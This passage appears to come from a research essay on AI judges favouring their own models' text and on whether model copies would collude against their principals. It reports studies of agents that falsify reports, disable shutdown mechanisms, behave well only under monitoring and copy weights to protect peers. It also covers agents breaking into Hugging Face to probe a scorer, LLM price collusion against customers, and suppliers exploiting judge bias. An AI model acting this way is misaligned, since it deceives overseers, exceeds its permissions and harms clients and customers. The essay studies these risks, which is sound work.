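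These comparisons combine a screener's preference for its own text with the preference models share for machine text. Xu and colleagues had three models choose between their own summaries and each other's. After the controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's. Llama was close to neutral, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own by about 18 points. Before the controls, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summary over its own about 70% of the time, while DeepSeek chose its own over GPT-4o's less often, 64% of the time.

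To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates appeared twice, once with a human summary and once with the screener's own, and the screener picked four of the ten résumés. An unbiased screener would pick two of each on average. Candidates with the screener's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If 60% more likely means 1.6 times as likely, these candidates took about 2.5 of the four places. If it means a difference of 60 percentage points, as similar phrases do elsewhere in the paper, they took about 3.5.

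The simulation included no résumés written by models other than the screener's, so it doesn't show what applicants gain by matching the screener's model. An applicant screened by GPT-4o might have done even better with a résumé written by DeepSeek.

### Cover letters read alongside a CV

Real screeners usually see more than a summary. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the eleven then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, both on the letter alone and on the letter and CV.

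When screeners saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, scored on average 0.45 points higher than other writers' letters for the same candidate. When screeners also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer was 0.12 points. Self-preference was also small with the CV visible. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for all writers, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But the nine screeners together favoured these writers by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 points respectively, so only about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points were specific to each model judging its own letters.

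Small differences in score can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues split each job's candidates into a stronger and a weaker half, based on each screener's scores for the CVs alone, then gave each half letters written by a different model. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of this. About two more would have lost theirs even if every candidate had used the same model, because adding letters changes some rankings.

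The figure of 1.8 is an average over all nine screeners, so it mostly reflects which writers models favour in general. It also depends on each screener's own assessment of who is stronger, which a recruiter might not share. Pagan and colleagues point out that advancing a weak candidate and removing a strong one have unequal consequences. An employer can still reject the weak candidate at the interview, but it never meets the strong one, and neither the employer nor that candidate learns that the choice of writing tool made the difference.

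### Peer review and research proposals

Models also help write both papers and their peer reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to detect text written with a model's help. At one conference, ICLR, model-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra 0.38 points disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the papers, although they could look like favouritism without that control. Assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the assisted papers were weak.

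People were involved in those reviews and may have corrected the models. Models reviewing alone show a clearer preference for machine-written work. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), human annotators compared 15 pairs of human and machine-written papers whose scores from the simulated reviewers had differed most. The simulated reviewers had favoured the machine-written papers, but the annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) found a similar pattern in research proposals. Human reviewers gave both human and machine-written proposals an average of about 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human proposals 3.59 and the machine-written ones 4.47, and ChatGPT gave almost the same scores. Both models scored ChatGPT's proposals highest, so there was no sign that either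 favoured its own developer's models.

### What the bias costs the buyer

Suppose agents handle 10,000 purchases like the pump maker's, each worth about $900,000, in which the two best proposals are nearly equal. The buyer's own model wrote one, and a different model wrote the other. An own-model premium of 0.05 would shift about 500 contracts from the rival to the supplier that used the buyer's model, and a premium of 0.019 would shift 190. If each shifted contract costs the buyer $500 in lost value, the total loss is $250,000 at the higher premium and $95,000 at the lower one.

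The smaller premium is Żatuchin's pooled estimate. Its 95% interval corresponds to a range from 80 contracts moving away from the buyer's model to 460 moving towards it. The larger premium lies just outside that interval. The estimate comes from choices between machine and human text, so applying it to choices between two machine-written proposals is an assumption.

The loss per contract is small because a slight bias changes the outcome only when the proposals are close. Treat the bias as a bonus of b dollars that the agent mentally adds to the proposal by its own model. The agent then makes a wrong choice only if the rival's proposal is better by less than b. If the differences in value are spread evenly between −R and +R, and the agent otherwise judges perfectly, then over N purchases

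contracts moved = N × b/(2R), average loss = b/2, total loss = N × b²/(4R).

With R at $10,000, a bonus of $1,000 moves 500 contracts at an average loss of $500, for the same total of $250,000. That is about 0.003% of the $9 billion spent. A premium of 0.019 corresponds to a bonus of $380, which reduces the average loss to $190 and the total to about $36,000. The earlier figure of $95,000 was too high because it was based on a fixed loss per contract.

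The loss grows with the square of the bias, so a large bias costs far more than a small one. A bonus of $10,000 would move half of the contracts and cost $25 million. Models choose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones more often than people do, by a margin similar to that shift. The shared preference for machine text could therefore cost buyers much more than the own-model premium, at least while some good suppliers still write their own proposals. The loss could also be larger if the agent relies on the prose because it can't check the facts, or if it removes a much better supplier from the shortlist before anyone reads the proposal.

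### Who gains

Biased choices mostly shift money from one supplier to another. At a price of $90 a valve, a supplier that would have accepted $80 gains $100,000 from the contract. If 500 contracts go to a different supplier because of bias, suppliers that used the buyer's model gain $50 million and their rivals lose the same amount. That is 200 times the $250,000 that the buyers lose.

None of this money goes to the model, and the bias need not serve any aim the model may have. A judge that finds familiar wording convincing would produce the same transfer, and would also reward a person who had learned to write in that style. If the judge marks down its own model's text, as some do, the transfer is reversed. The model's developer could benefit if suppliers buy access to the model to match their customers, whether or not anyone intended the bias.

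A supplier that discovers the bias can exploit it. It might learn which model the buyer uses from an advertisement or a software contract, or submit differently worded proposals to see which win. Researchers have simulated similar situations. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a buying agent chooses among eight products 200 times. A seller's model then receives the market shares and rewrites one product's description, without inventing features, and the buying agent chooses another 200 times. In *Toolflation* (2026), the sellers are agents offering software tools. They receive every rival's description and data on how often buyers selected each tool in the previous round, and their only instruction is to be selected more often. Nothing in that instruction suggests exaggerating, but the study reports that the sellers' rewriting distorts the market.

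Getting a higher score from an AI peer reviewer can take little effort. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 conference papers using simple prompts. After a single rewrite, all three model reviewers raised their scores more often than they lowered them. The increases tended to be larger with the two GPT reviewers than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the paper interprets as self-preference. But no Claude model rewrote the papers, so the GPT reviewers may just respond more strongly to any polishing.

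A supplier may gain little by matching the buyer's exact model. Wu and colleagues' study of search engines found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared most preferences. Żatuchin reports that tailoring text to one engine in that study added only 1% to 8%. Writing to suit preferences that models generally share would bring most of the benefit and work with every buyer.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy Xu and colleagues tried was to tell the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé and focus on quality. They also tried a majority vote among the screener and two small Llama models that had shown little self-preference. The table shows the screener's bias towards its own summaries over human ones, in percentage points.

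| Screener | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Xu and colleagues chose these remedies to weaken self-recognition, but the results don't show that the remedies had this effect. The instruction concerned the difference between people and AI, which a model can detect without recognising its own text.

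The vote may have worked mainly by adding noise. Two judges that flipped coins would outvote the screener a quarter of the time, and this alone would halve its bias, from 82 points to 41 for GPT-4o. It would also halve the screener's advantage over guessing when one résumé really was better. The smaller Llama model's choices were almost unrelated to any text feature the researchers measured, so they may have been close to random. Xu and colleagues report how much the bias fell, but not whether the panel still picked good résumés.

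A panel of capable judges from different developers would avoid this problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends a majority vote that leaves out any judge related to the model being judged. To apply that rule, the pump maker would need to know which model wrote each proposal, and suppliers have a reason not to say. Even if they did, a panel can't remove a preference that all its members share, and *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) warns that models trained on similar data may share one. In the study of physics proposals, all four AI reviewers favoured machine-written text, so a vote among them would have kept the bias.

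Standardising the wording deals with style more directly. Żatuchin reports that Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The choice of rewriter matters, because harmful self-preference rose when Mahbub and Feng had the judge itself rewrite a rival's answer. Rewriting can also drop an important detail. The pump maker could avoid both problems by having suppliers fill in a form with the price, steel grade, delivery date and warranty, which leaves little room for style.

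A form also makes it easier to use criteria the buyer can check. An ordinary program can compare prices and reject a valve with the wrong pressure rating, whoever wrote the proposal. Where a model is still needed, asking it a narrow factual question may leave less room for bias. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) asked panels of three models whether AI reviewers had found an error planted in a paper. When the panel split, the judge from the reviewer's own family gave the minority answer about a quarter of the time, compared with a third by chance. This is only weak evidence against bias. A judge biased toward the reviewer would be in the minority less often when the majority said the reviewer had found the error, and more often when the majority said the reviewer had missed it, so the two effects could cancel.

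Some judges still show the bias when the criteria are checkable. Pombal and colleagues found that some favoured their own text even when a program could verify every requirement. Adding facts can also affect judges differently. When Pagan and colleagues showed the screeners a CV, most became less sensitive to which model had written the letter, but DeepSeek V3.2 became more sensitive. A supplier can put a false delivery date in a form as easily as in a letter, so the pump maker still has to verify the answers it uses to award the contract.

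A person can also check the proposals that the model marks for rejection. The research funder La Caixa already does this, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). It uses language models to find the weakest proposals, then rejects one at this stage only if two human experts both agree with the model. The pump maker would need two people to skim up to 35 rejected proposals, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

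## Whether copies would cooperate against their principals

A biased judge can cost the pump maker money without interacting with another copy of itself. For copies to cooperate, however, two instances working for opposed sides would have to do something for each other that at least one side would object to. If the pump maker and the supplier both negotiate through model A, this happens only if every condition in the table holds.

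| Condition | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The copies meet | Likely if a few models handle most of the work |
| Each identifies the other | Easy when somebody announces the models, unreliable otherwise |
| The favour survives a real cost | Shown for Claude Opus 4.8, with announced identities |
| The favour survives contrary instructions | Little direct evidence for copies, though agents have broken instructions to protect other agents |
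| The other side returns the favour | Mixed results from games between real copies |
| A principal ends up worse off | Depends on the situation; price-setting experiments show harm to customers instead |

How often copies meet depends on how concentrated the market for models is. Suppose four models handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all negotiations, and firms choose their models independently. Two agents then run the same model with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, and a firm that uses the most popular model meets a copy 40% of the time. Without labels, the copies would often fail to recognise each other. In the earlier example of weak recognition, a model identified 24% of messages by copies as its own. If two copies each had a 24% chance of recognising the other, independently, both would succeed in only about 6% of meetings between copies.

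When agents return each other's favours, often neither firm is harmed, because equal price concessions cancel out. Cooperation hurts a firm only if the agents exchange favours that don't cancel out, such as accepting each other's claims without checking them.

### Why a copy might cooperate

Suppose each agent can either disclose what its firm needs or bluff about it. If both disclose, they find a delivery schedule that suits both firms, and each firm gains 3 points. If both bluff, each gains 1. If one discloses and the other bluffs, the bluffer's firm gains 5 and the other firm gains nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm does better if its own agent bluffs, whatever the other agent does, but both firms do worse if both agents bluff than if both disclose.

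An agent might disclose because it gives some weight to the other firm's payoff. If w is that weight, the agent maximises

own firm's payoff + w × other firm's payoff.

If the agent expects the other to disclose, disclosing is worth 3 + 3w and bluffing is worth 5, so it discloses if w exceeds 2/3. If it expects a bluff, disclosing is worth 5w and bluffing is worth 1 + w, so it discloses if w exceeds 1/4. An agent with w above 2/3 therefore discloses whatever it expects. If w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent discloses when it expects a bluff but bluffs when it expects disclosure, so moderate generosity is not enough for reliable cooperation.

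An agent that gives no weight to the other firm could still cooperate if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. Let q be the probability that the two choices match. Disclosing is then worth 3q on average, and bluffing is worth q + 5(1 − q). Disclosing is better if

3q > q + 5(1 − q), which means q > 5/7,

or about 71%. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory.

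Causal decision theorists reject the argument. The supplier's agent chooses in another conversation, and nothing the pump maker's agent does at that moment can change that choice. Bluffing earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy discloses, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy bluffs. Since bluffing is better either way, a high chance of a match is no reason to disclose. A defender of the evidential view can reply that causal reasoners predictably get 1 point each when they meet their copies, while evidential reasoners get 3. The causal theorist can accept this and still hold that it is only a reason to send an evidential reasoner to the negotiation, and doesn't make disclosing the better choice for an agent already there.

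Two copies of the same model won't always make the same choice, because a language model's output is partly random. If an agent knew that its model discloses 80% of the time in this situation, it would learn nothing more about its copy's choice from its own. Its own choice is evidence about the copy's only if the agent is unsure how often the model discloses. Suppose the model either discloses 90% of the time or bluffs 90% of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The copies then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is above the required 5/7. If the rate is 80% instead of 90%, the probability is 0.68, which is too low.

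Some real models match almost perfectly when they have the same instructions. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), small models from four developers set prices for competing firms. Every firm run by Gemini opened at 3.00 and every firm run by Claude opened at 2.50, in 220 cases each, before the agents had seen any rival's price. The opening prices of the GPT and DeepSeek firms varied widely. But the pump maker's agent and the supplier's agent have opposite tasks, so even a very consistent model might choose differently in the two roles.

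The two kinds of reasoning lead to different behaviour when only one agent has a choice. That agent has no choice by its copy to predict, so only the weight it puts on the other side's payoff matters. In the purchasing test by Cassel and colleagues, Opus gave money to recipients that could offer nothing in return, which fits a positive weight. That weight could be small. If Opus gave up one purchase so that the other agent could make eight, and all the items were equally valuable, any weight above 1/8 would justify the gift, but a weight of 1/8 would not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

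### Who gains and who loses

In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation raises each firm's gain from 1 to 3, so both principals should welcome it. The pump maker has reason to object only if its agent would also disclose to agents that bluff. A supplier running model B could exploit such an agent by claiming to run A. Suppose a share f of the agents that claim to run A are impostors that always bluff. An agent that discloses to all of them earns 3(1 − f) on average. This is better than the 1 point from mutual bluffing as long as f is below 2/3.

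Cooperation between sellers has a similar structure, but it harms their customers. In Lee's market, four firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 each to make. If they compete, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per period. If they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A firm that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price benefits every seller's principal. It raises the firms' combined profit by 0.48 but reduces the customers' benefit, net of what they pay, by 0.66.

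Now suppose some of the valves leak, and the two firms argue over a $50,000 refund. This dispute is zero-sum, because every dollar the supplier keeps comes from the pump maker. An agent would give up a dollar of its own firm's money to save the other firm a dollar only if w exceeded 1, meaning that it valued the other firm's interests above its own firm's. The evidential argument doesn't support conceding either, because matching concessions cancel out. Two copies with a weight of 0.8 would therefore never give way over the refund, even though they would always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above. Few real disputes are purely zero-sum, however. A quick settlement saves both firms legal costs, and an agent inclined to give way could use that saving to justify a concession.

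### A public goods game

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more when told that they are playing against themselves. They used a public goods game with two players and 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players split it equally. If a player contributes C points and the two together contribute T, that player earns

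(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

Each contributed point therefore returns 0.8 points to the player and gives 0.8 to the other. The net loss is 0.2 per point, so a player who puts a weight above 1/4 on the other's payoff should contribute everything. This makes cooperation much easier than in the prisoner's dilemma above.

GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. In half of the games, the instructions described the opponent only as another AI agent, and in the other half they falsely said it had the player's own model name. The instructions also told each player to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or did neither. Long and Teplica ran 100 games for each combination. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told that the opponent had its name, in games where both players had the same kind of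 instructions.

| Version and instructions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, collective | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
| First version, neutral | +0.51 | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| First version, selfish | +2.98 | +3.25 | +1.96 | +2.64 |
| Second version, collective | −0.47 | −0.26 | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Second version, neutral | +0.30 | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.40 |
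| Second version, selfish | +0.15 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

In the first version, models with selfish instructions contributed 2 to 3 points more when the opponent had their name. They may have expected a copy to match their contributions, as the evidential argument would suggest, or trusted it to reciprocate. A general fondness for copies doesn't fit the results, because models with collective instructions contributed less when the opponent had their name. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

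Most of the effect disappeared in the second version, in which the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. The repetition had affected Sonnet 4 in some of the earlier games. In one, it counted seven reminders and interpreted them as increasingly emphasising competition. So some of the large differences in the first version may have been reactions to the reminders.

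The experiment also has no condition in which the opponent has another model's name, so it can't rule out that naming any specific model would change the contributions. It is also unclear whether the players always recognised the name as their own. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when used through the programming interface, favoured its own name only if its instructions said which model it was. Long and Teplica's instructions named the opponent, and Sonnet 4 once took its own name as a sign that it was playing against "another AI".

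In a third study, the opponents really were copies. Four instances of one model played together with the same instructions, in 50 games per condition. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when told that the others were the same model, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more, although both had contributed less under these instructions in the first version. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 contributed less, and Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instructions. So real copies sometimes return each other's cooperation, but this varies too much by model and instructions to predict how the valve agents would behave.

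### Setting prices

Repeated dealings give selfish agents a reason to cooperate even if they know nothing about each other. Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability d of another. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Both cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Cooperating throughout has an expected total of 3/(1 − d), while defecting now gives 5 plus an expected d/(1 − d) from later rounds. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if d is at least 1/2, so copies could cooperate this way without favouring each other or believing that they choose alike.

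In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents could not exchange messages and did not know that the rival was a computer program, let alone that it ran the same model. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, at the customers' expense. In a later run with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

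The agents tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. They rarely wrote about price wars in their plans, but when they did, 221 of the 239 sentences were about avoiding one. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. When the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. When the two firms used different versions of the instructions, prices stayed high, and the agent with the lower price earned more.

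Both firms used the same model in these experiments, so the results alone can't show whether sharing a model matters. Lee tested this by varying which models set prices in a market of four firms. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Lee ran each of the eleven combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run. Again, the agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not identify the rivals.

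Lee's collusion index is 0 when firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. The customer index is 1 when customers do as well as they would under competition and 0 when they do as badly as they would under a monopoly. The table shows eight of the combinations.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Customer index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 |
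| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Same-model markets had an average index of 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Collusion depended more on which models were in the market than on whether they were the same. Gemini and Claude together colluded more than either did with its own copies. Only the market with one of each model scored significantly below the same-model average, and that result was no longer significant in one of two tests after correction for multiple comparisons.

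The GPT markets scored below zero because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Something similar happened in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets. The agents kept their shared opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative outcome, although each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. In these markets, the copies' identical habits hurt their own principals as well as the customers, even though no agent was trying to help another.

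In mixed markets, principals faced a different risk, that of losing profit to a firm using another model. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the DeepSeek firms charged about six cents less on average and earned more, by about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The advantage lasted because Gemini rarely cut its price in response once the market had settled. Copies that settle on the same price share the profit equally, so a firm might do better against a copy of its own agent, which is less likely to undercut it.

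In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of firms that choose how much of two products to sell. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each withdrawing from one product. According to Lee, three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs colluded to broadly similar degrees, and similarity did not make the same-model pairs collude more. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but a written prohibition in the agents' instructions did not.

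These experiments provide no evidence that copies favour each other, because the agents did not know which models they were facing and were following their principals' instructions to make money. They do show that agents can cause harm together without identifying each other, and that using different models does not reliably prevent it. A bargaining experiment could separate shared habits from favouritism. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* already includes pairings of a model with itself. Subtracting the average result of mixed pairings from the result of these self-pairings would show what copies do differently, as with the own-model premium for judges. Repeating the test with the models' names announced would show how much the names add.

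### Protecting other agents from shutdown

Agents sometimes disobey their instructions in order to help another agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where doing the assigned task would lead to another agent's shutdown. In one, the model had to grade the other agent's work, which was too poor to pass, and a failing grade meant shutdown for that agent. In another, it had to clear files from a server that held the other agent's weights.

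All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being asked to. They introduced errors into their reports, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved well only when they expected monitoring, or copied the weights to another server. In some conditions, the rate reached 99%. Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models learned about their relationship with the other agent from documents they came across during the task.

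The researchers varied the other agent's record of working with the tested model. A trust score of 9.5 out of 10 marked a good partner, 5.2 a mixed one and 2.1 a bad one. The models protected good partners most, but they also protected bad ones. This comparison tests the effect of the partner's record, not its model, so it doesn't show whether a model would protect its own copy more than an unrelated model. In some cases, the other agent's name may have hinted that it was the same model. Rzeczpospolita's *Badacze odkryli, że modele AI potrafią np. kłamać*, a Polish newspaper report on the research, quotes Gemini 3 defending an agent called "Gemini Agent 2".

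A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, suggests that the behaviour is not loyalty to AI systems in particular. It reproduced the effect of a good record in most scenarios, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as often as the AI agent, so they may simply be reluctant to harm a colleague. This reluctance would also help an unrelated model, so it gives copies no special reason to cooperate.

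The replication used another model to classify Kimi K2.5's reasoning in cases where Kimi moved weights without permission. In 99% of those cases, Kimi's reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a reason for going ahead anyway. An agent can therefore understand what its principal wants and still put another agent first. More reasoning reduced the behaviour in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 but increased it in Gemini 3 Flash.

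The pump maker's agent faces a different conflict. If it bargains hard, the supplier's agent gets a worse deal for its client, but nobody shuts that agent down. The two agents may also never have worked together, and a good working history was the factor that most clearly strengthened the protection. Agents that negotiate with each other every week could build such a history.

### The Hugging Face attack

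In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

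That explains the aim of the attack better than it explains why so many agents took part. Cassel and colleagues quote METR's finding that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some also tested techniques for the others' benefit, even though this lowered their own task scores. This is evidence that agents will accept worse results to help one another outside an experiment designed to measure generosity.

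The agents may have been inclined to help one another for several reasons. Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents may have treated the whole group as their own identity, so helping another agent would have seemed like helping themselves. Soffer and colleagues note that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and faced strong pressure to follow the group's norms. Conformity may therefore partly explain their cooperation, which would fit Chen's finding that agents copy the behaviour they see in their group.

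The agents all came from one developer, so we can't tell whether they would have given another developer's agents the same help. None of them worked for a client whose interests conflicted with those of another agent's client, so they could help each other without betraying a client. Although the agents acted together against what OpenAI wanted and harmed an outside company, it doesn't follow that one of them would betray a client to help a copy on the other side of a negotiation. An experiment could come closer to testing this by assigning half of the agents to each of two opposing clients and mixing models from several developers on each side.

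### Objections and replies

Most of the measured effects are small, which is one reason to doubt that copies would cooperate against their principals. In the public goods game, the model's own name changed contributions by about half a point or less out of 10 under neutral instructions. Group labels also have much less influence when generosity requires a sacrifice. However, these averages can hide a large effect in one model. In the purchasing test, the Opus label raised the rate of giving by about 34 percentage points. That test involved a small sacrifice and a large benefit to the recipient, so it is a poor guide to cases where one firm loses a dollar for every dollar the other gains. It is a better guide to favours that require little sacrifice but help the other side a lot, such as revealing a deadline.

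Researchers usually told models who the other agent was. Models are weak at recognising their copies, so the effect would be smaller without that information. But agents can introduce themselves, and many systems already display model names. The pricing experiments also show that agents can reach a harmful outcome without knowing who their rivals are, so hiding model names would not prevent such outcomes. This is a reason to worry about models' shared habits, but it isn't evidence that copies recognise and favour each other.

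Assigned roles are a stronger reason to doubt that copies would cooperate against their principals. When Cassel and colleagues told Opus that its aim was to get its own service's work done, it almost never shared its test capacity. A negotiator's instructions are usually just as clear about whose interests come first. Neither the shutdown nor the market results show a preference for copies overriding a clear duty to a client. The agents that protected others from shutdown did so despite having clear tasks, but they did as much for people. The market agents kept colluding despite a written prohibition, but they had a profit goal that collusion served. A direct test would give the pump maker's agent strict instructions to get the best price, tell it truthfully or falsely that the supplier's agent runs the same model, and measure what it concedes and which claims it fails to check.

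Finally, some models treat their own copies worse than other agents. Grok gave less to other instances of Grok, though perhaps partly because they rarely asked for help. Llama 4 contributed less to its copies when it had selfish instructions. So copies don't always favour each other, but the problem could be common even if only one widely used model favours its copies. If that model represents 40% of the parties in negotiations, and parties are paired at random, its copies face each other in 16% of negotiations. Distrust between copies can also hurt the firms they represent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two agents that both bluff because they distrust each other earn 1 point each for their firms instead of 3.
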